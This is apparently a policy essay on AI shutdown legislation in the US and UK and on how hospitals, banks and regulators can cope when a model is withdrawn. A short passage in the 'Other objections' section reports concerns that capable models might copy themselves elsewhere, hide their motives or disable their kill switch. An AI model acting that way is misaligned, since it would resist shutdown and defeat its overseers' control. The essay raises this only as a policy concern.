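California's legislature addressed some of these problems in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training and every copy still under the developer's control, but not copies that others had downloaded. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would shut a model down.

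California's SB 1047 would have required a developer shutting down a model to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This duty was weak because "as appropriate" left a lot to the developer, which often doesn't know what its customers use the model for. But it would have applied at the moment of the shutdown, and neither the American nor the British proposal of 2026 contains a duty that does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

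Newsom's objection is somewhat relevant to dependence. A modest model that sorts emergency calls could cause great harm if it failed or became unavailable, but neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 would cover it if it had been cheap to train.

### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

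Paul objected mainly that the requirement was too broad. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He suggested that a bipartisan committee study the subject first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The next day Paul called it "crazy" to try to regulate a whole industry in a single day, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

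The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds partly address this, since they would exempt a small company that makes prescription software. But the software is still exposed if it runs on a covered model, because someone outside the company can already shut that model off.

Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power it might abuse. But it would have changed little in June, when Anthropic had a working switch and did not think it should use it. It also leaves the decision with a company whose own losses don't reliably indicate how much others would lose.

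### Other objections

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed the whole discussion as a sign of "how nontechnical various people are". Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Gates wants mandatory monitoring instead, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. That is a fair criticism of some of the speeches about rogue AI, but it doesn't refute the case for a switch against misuse, where the model is perfectly obedient and the question is whether anyone will tell its provider to stop. Monitoring and shutdown also work together, since a provider that notices an attack needs some way to end it.

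Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises nearly the opposite worry, that clever models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. The House bill sensibly treats some of this behaviour as grounds for an order, but closing a model's API will not stop it if it has already copied itself to other machines. DW adds that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-seeking companies. Inspections and fines reduce that problem, as would the British clause's power to turn systems off directly.

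Civil libertarians have reason to worry about the account-suspension clause. It would require providers to be able to cut off any user whom the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or even the provider's terms of service. Suppose officials name the accounts of a group that organises protests. The bill doesn't clearly oblige the company to close them outside an emergency, but the company may do so anyway to avoid a dispute with the department that regulates it. The bill would give the users no right to learn the reason or to appeal, and freedom-of-information laws would not apply to what the company told the department in confidence.

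This danger is plausible because a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The bill provides for consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and the right to go to court, but these safeguards mostly protect the company and apply only after an emergency order. It would be easy to add a rule requiring officials to give a suspended user their reasons and a quick hearing before someone independent.

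Safety groups mostly support the House bill but say it doesn't go far enough. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called it a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* that no current law guarantees that companies can shut a system down. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters might answer differently if the question mentioned that their own hospital or bank could lose the model too.

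The industry fears that such rules will slow it down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust developers who can stop their own systems. That may be true when the developer controls the switch, but foreign customers, at least, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in June from a switch that a government controlled.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

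H.R. 9917 is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it hasn't passed by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he will have more influence over what comes to a vote when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

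Kennedy's bill has made no reported progress since Paul's objection. Kennedy told Fox News that Senate Republicans had "no appetite" for doing anything about AI. The Next Web's *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026) reported a similar mood in both parties that week, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down. Democratic senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Warner is right, Congress will likely write the rules for a shutdown during an emergency, when it will have the least time to consider the people who depend on the model.

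Two other House bills overlap with Lieu's. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that stops states from going further. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, published a summary in November of a proposal that would let stronger state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed.

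A new Congress could still face a veto. Before the midterm elections, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. He would have less reason than most presidents to want this bill, because his administration has already shown that it can get a model withdrawn in an evening without the law.

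## How can the switch be kept and the fragility reduced?

Providers, customers and regulators can make a withdrawal less damaging without giving up the power to withdraw a model. Providers can keep an older model running and agree in advance which users will keep access. Customers can test a backup before they need it, and European financial regulators already require banks to plan for losing a supplier. These measures protect customers well when one company has a fault or a dispute, but help much less against a government order that covers many models at once.

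### What providers can do

A provider can start with the narrowest measure that is likely to work, such as blocking one capability. If the block fails, attackers keep their access while the provider finds out. The provider could limit that risk by deciding beforehand to withdraw the model if the jailbreak still works after a set time, such as six hours.

Warning customers before withdrawing a model helps them prepare but also gives attackers more time. If a withdrawal would cost customers $5 million without warning but $2 million with a day's notice, the notice is worthwhile only if misuse during that day would do less than $3 million of harm. The provider can sometimes avoid this choice by blocking the dangerous capability at once and withdrawing the rest of the model a day later. It shouldn't warn a customer it suspects of serious misuse, who could use the time to copy data or open new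 accounts.

Even when a model must be withdrawn immediately, customers need to know why and for how long. After the June withdrawal, Nadia Kadhim, head of the European AI research non-profit Aithos, complained that necessary services could stop without proper notice, "the right to information or the right to appeal" (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*). A hospital might wait out a two-day interruption but start moving to another model if it expected to wait a month. Anthropic could hardly have told its customers how long the interruption would last, because the government had not told it what to fix.

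Keeping an earlier model ready is probably the most useful of these measures, and it has the best evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that customers could often fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 in June, which the order did not affect. The provider has to maintain the older model, but it may not need many spare chips, since withdrawing the new model frees the chips that ran it.

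An earlier model is no help if it has the same fault, and it may be too weak for work that customers designed around its successor. Providers also retire old models. They could make this fallback more dependable by promising in their contracts to keep each model available for, say, a year after the next one comes out.

### Sparing essential users

A provider could withdraw a model from everyone except users whose work affects people's safety. Electricity companies often do something similar when they exempt hospitals from rolling blackouts.

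Such an exemption could make the switch easier to use. In the earlier example, withdrawing a heavily used model cost $4 billion and was justified only if the chance of averting $10 billion of harm was above 40%. Suppose hospitals, banks and similar users bear $2.4 billion of that cost, and exempting them allows 5% of the harm to occur because criminals steal some of their keys. The withdrawal would then cost $1.6 billion and avert $9.5 billion of harm if the danger were real, so officials could justify it when the chance of real danger was above 17%.

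The provider would have to do most of the work before an emergency, starting by deciding which tasks are essential. Treating a whole hospital as essential would be too broad, because its software for spotting dangerous drug combinations may need the model every minute, while discharge letters can wait a few hours and the press office can wait for weeks. The provider could issue a separate key for each essential task and let only those keys work during a withdrawal. It would verify the hospital's identity, record who is responsible for each key, and limit the key to the hospital's own network and its usual number of requests.

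If the hospital buys the model through Microsoft, both companies need the same list. They also need to test it, because an untested setting could easily cut off the people it was meant to spare.

A provider can't exempt anyone from a government order on its own, but officials can. In June they allowed some customers to use Mythos 5 again, but this took two weeks and left out foreign customers. If officials and the company had agreed on a list of exempt customers beforehand, they could have used it on the first evening.

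Criminals, providers and officials could all abuse exemptions. Criminals would have a strong reason to steal an exempt key, since it would be one of the few that still worked. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that closed its service even to trusted customers for this reason. A provider might sell exemptions to its largest customers, or refuse them to firms that compete with it. Officials might leave out a charity or newspaper they disliked. Once the most influential organisations had their access back, they would have less reason to press for others to regain theirs.

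Published criteria, yearly renewal and a right of appeal would reduce these problems. A health or financial regulator seems better qualified than an AI company to judge who is essential, although it would need staff to review applications. Small clinics would need help with the paperwork, or the list would be mostly large hospital groups.

### How much does a second provider help?

After the June withdrawal, many advisers told companies to use more than one provider. This works very well against ordinary outages if the providers fail independently. A year has 8,760 hours, so a provider that is up 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of them. Suppose a customer can switch instantly to a second provider with the same record. If the two fail independently, the time they are both down is:

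**0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 = 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year**

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, such as a fault in a network they both use. Shared faults then take both providers down for 4.4 hours, and separate faults overlap for about another 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, roughly 20 times as long as before.

| Arrangement | Time without either model in a year |
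|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two providers, independent faults | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, a tenth of downtime shared | 4.6 hours |
| Two providers, half of downtime shared | 22 hours |
| Two providers, a tenth shared, and one order removes both for 19 days | About 460 hours |

Status reports seldom name a cause, so it is hard to tell which of these rows applies to a particular pair of providers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's own language-model services. Two models that run in the same data centres could therefore fail together even if different companies built them, so a customer should ask where each one runs.

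The assumption of 99.5% may also be generous. Wu counted 838 hours of disruption at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI over 15,600 hours from January 2025, or between 5% and 6% of the time. Many of these incidents affected only one product or some users, so a typical customer probably lost much less. But if a customer did lose each service that often, and the outages were independent, both would be down together for about 27 hours a year. Joint downtime is the product of the two rates, so it rises about a hundredfold when each provider is down ten times as often.

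The calculation also assumes that switching to another model is instant. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents in services that run language models, recommends more automation, including failover, which moves requests to a working system. Automatic switching between models suits a tool that summarises emails, but for a bank's fraud checks, a person should probably approve the change, since the second model may miss frauds that the first would catch.

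### When one order removes the spare too

The arithmetic above assumes that failures are accidental, but a government chooses which models an order covers. If officials withdraw every model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, they will also withdraw any backup good enough to replace the first model at that work. If they bar foreigners from all American models, a customer in Europe loses Claude, GPT and Gemini at once.

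Even a 2% chance each year that a single such order removes both models for 19 days, roughly as long as the June withdrawal, would add an average of about nine hours of downtime a year. That is about twice the 4.6 hours from all the ordinary faults in the example. The average understates the damage, because a hospital can catch up more easily after many short interruptions than after one long one.

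A customer can reduce this risk by choosing a backup model that is unlikely to be covered by the same order as the main one. A hospital in Lyon might pair Claude with a French model to guard against an American order. A weaker model is less likely to fall under an order about dangerous abilities, and it may still write good discharge letters. A company that uses AI to search its own software for flaws has a harder problem, because a model weak enough to avoid such an order may not be able to find the flaws.

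### What it costs to change models

Changing models can take very little programming for simple software. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how developers of open-source applications replaced the models in their software. The table shows the median change for each type of application.

| Type of application | Share of applications | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends instructions to a model and uses the reply | 78% | 2 | 6 |
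| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model to use | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training for the task | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The last type needs the most work because developers have to repeat the old model's extra training on the new one. In a smaller set of manually checked cases, the medians for the three more complex types were between 224 and 411 lines.

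In 94% of cases, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into the code. In an emergency, a company would have to release a new version of its software instead of changing a setting. Only about 4.5% of the changes added a layer that makes it easier to swap models. Such a layer made the next change smaller but did not lead developers to make it in time.

Besides changing its code, a company that switches models has to check that the new one does the job as well as the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) explains why this is slow. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so a fair test has to adapt them to each candidate first. The company then has to compare the quality of the answers, the speed in each region and the price. The paper estimates that companies have to do this about once a year because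 models are retired.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the same difficulty in Tursio, a search product for businesses. OpenAI had warned that instructions written for other models might not work immediately with GPT-4.1, which followed them more literally and guessed less at what the user meant. Tursio's developers added new instructions and built tests for future moves. This example shows why changing models takes work, but a single product can't show how much work is typical.

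The hospital's discharge-letter software is the simplest type, and a programmer might change its six lines in an hour. Checking the results would take longer. Doctors would need 20 hours to compare 300 letters from the old and new models at four minutes each. Writing all 120 of a day's letters by hand takes the doctors 16 hours more than checking the model's drafts, so by the second day of a withdrawal the test would have saved more time than it took. If the main model and the spare each change once a year, the hospital needs two tests, or 40 hours a year. That is worth it for a hospital that expects to lose its model for three days a year, but less clearly so for one that expects to lose it for a day every ten years.

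### Manual procedures and drills

A manual procedure is the only backup that no provider or government can withdraw. It works better if people design it beforehand. In the earlier example, the doctors had time to write only 60 of the day's 120 letters by hand. If the hospital had prepared a short form for the diagnosis, medicines and next appointment, and each form took half as long as a full letter, the doctors could have covered all 120 patients.

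To find out whether this works, the hospital could disable its own key on one ward for a morning. The test would show whether staff can find the form and still write a letter themselves. It might also reveal that the booking chatbot uses the same model. The hospital would need extra doctors on duty to keep patients safe, so it shouldn't start with the whole building.

There is little direct evidence on how much such drills help with AI. One reason to hold them is that managers who write a backup plan without trying it may well underestimate how long work will take without a model, as participants in the Korean diary study often did.

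### What financial regulators require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to withstand technology failures and recover from them. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual report under the act (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

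Suppose a bank uses Claude to check payments for fraud. Under *Article 28 General principles* (2022), part of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the bank must list the contract in a register. Before signing, it must assess whether the service supports a critical or important function and whether the contract would make it too dependent on a few suppliers. If the function is critical or important, the bank needs an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. It must test the plan, review it periodically, and be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business or giving its clients worse service.

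This standard is hard to meet with a hosted model. Customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the June order, so a bank that relied on it for critical work could have met the standard only with a backup that was already working. The act's introductory text also suggests that contracts include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps serving a departing customer. This would help in a commercial dispute, but a provider can't keep serving customers if its government has made the service illegal.

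On 31 July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors published a statement on how firms should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models under DORA. In its summary, *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects suppliers to face closer questions about their resilience and subcontractors. Questions about subcontractors are especially useful because they can reveal a model that a bank depends on without knowing it.

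The supervisors can also oversee a supplier directly if they designate it as critical. They consider how important the supplier is to the financial system, whether firms use it for essential work and how easily those firms could replace it. They began with data from the firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. An overseer can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes.

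OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the EU list. Officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. Banks might find it easier to justify buying from a supervised supplier.

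Britain has a separate regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms at once. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. The Treasury designated four cloud companies in July 2026 and five more firms on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Google and some of the others also sell AI models, but the oversight covers only particular services that the financial system relies on, which may not include the models.

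According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, British regulators can require a designated company to test how it would cope with particular emergencies, report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, and assess its own resilience. They can also commission expert reviews. An obvious test for an AI developer would be to simulate an order to withdraw its best model at five o'clock on a Friday. The exercise would show whether its older models could take the extra traffic and whether it could reach the banks that needed to switch first.

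Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The government has good reason to do so before banks rely on them more heavily. But the Treasury expects to designate only a few companies, and supervisors would need people who understand AI models. Designation as a critical supplier might also strengthen the impression that a provider is too important to switch off.

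Designation doesn't relieve banks of responsibility for contingency planning, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Neither regime covers hospitals, and neither could stop an American company from obeying an American order. But European and British regulators can make sure that banks have an alternative provider.

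### A standby that nobody can recall

A customer's best protection against a foreign order to cut off access is to run an open-weight model on its own machines. The customer then pays for chips that may sit idle most of the year, staff to maintain the model, and safeguards that a provider would normally supply.

A more capable open-weight standby makes the switch less disruptive but also less effective at stopping misuse. Suppose an open-weight model could do everything Fable 5 does. If the government withdrew Fable 5, a hospital that kept a copy of the open-weight model would lose almost nothing, and the same would be true of a criminal who had downloaded it.

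If the best open-weight models are too weak to help attackers much, withdrawing a hosted model can still prevent a lot of harm, but some customers will have no adequate replacement. For most essential work, the weakness of open-weight models matters little, because a model can write discharge letters or sort insurance claims without being able to break into a network. A small model trained for one task may be enough. Regulators can therefore ask firms for a standby that does the essential task adequately. Requiring a standby as good as the hosted model would increase demand for the strongest open-weight models.

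The conflict is much more serious for people who need the dangerous ability itself for legitimate work, such as security staff trying to find flaws before criminals do. A provider could give a few of them a private copy of the hosted model, under an arrangement like the Pentagon's, without publishing the weights. But the provider couldn't switch off those copies, and each one would be another target for thieves.
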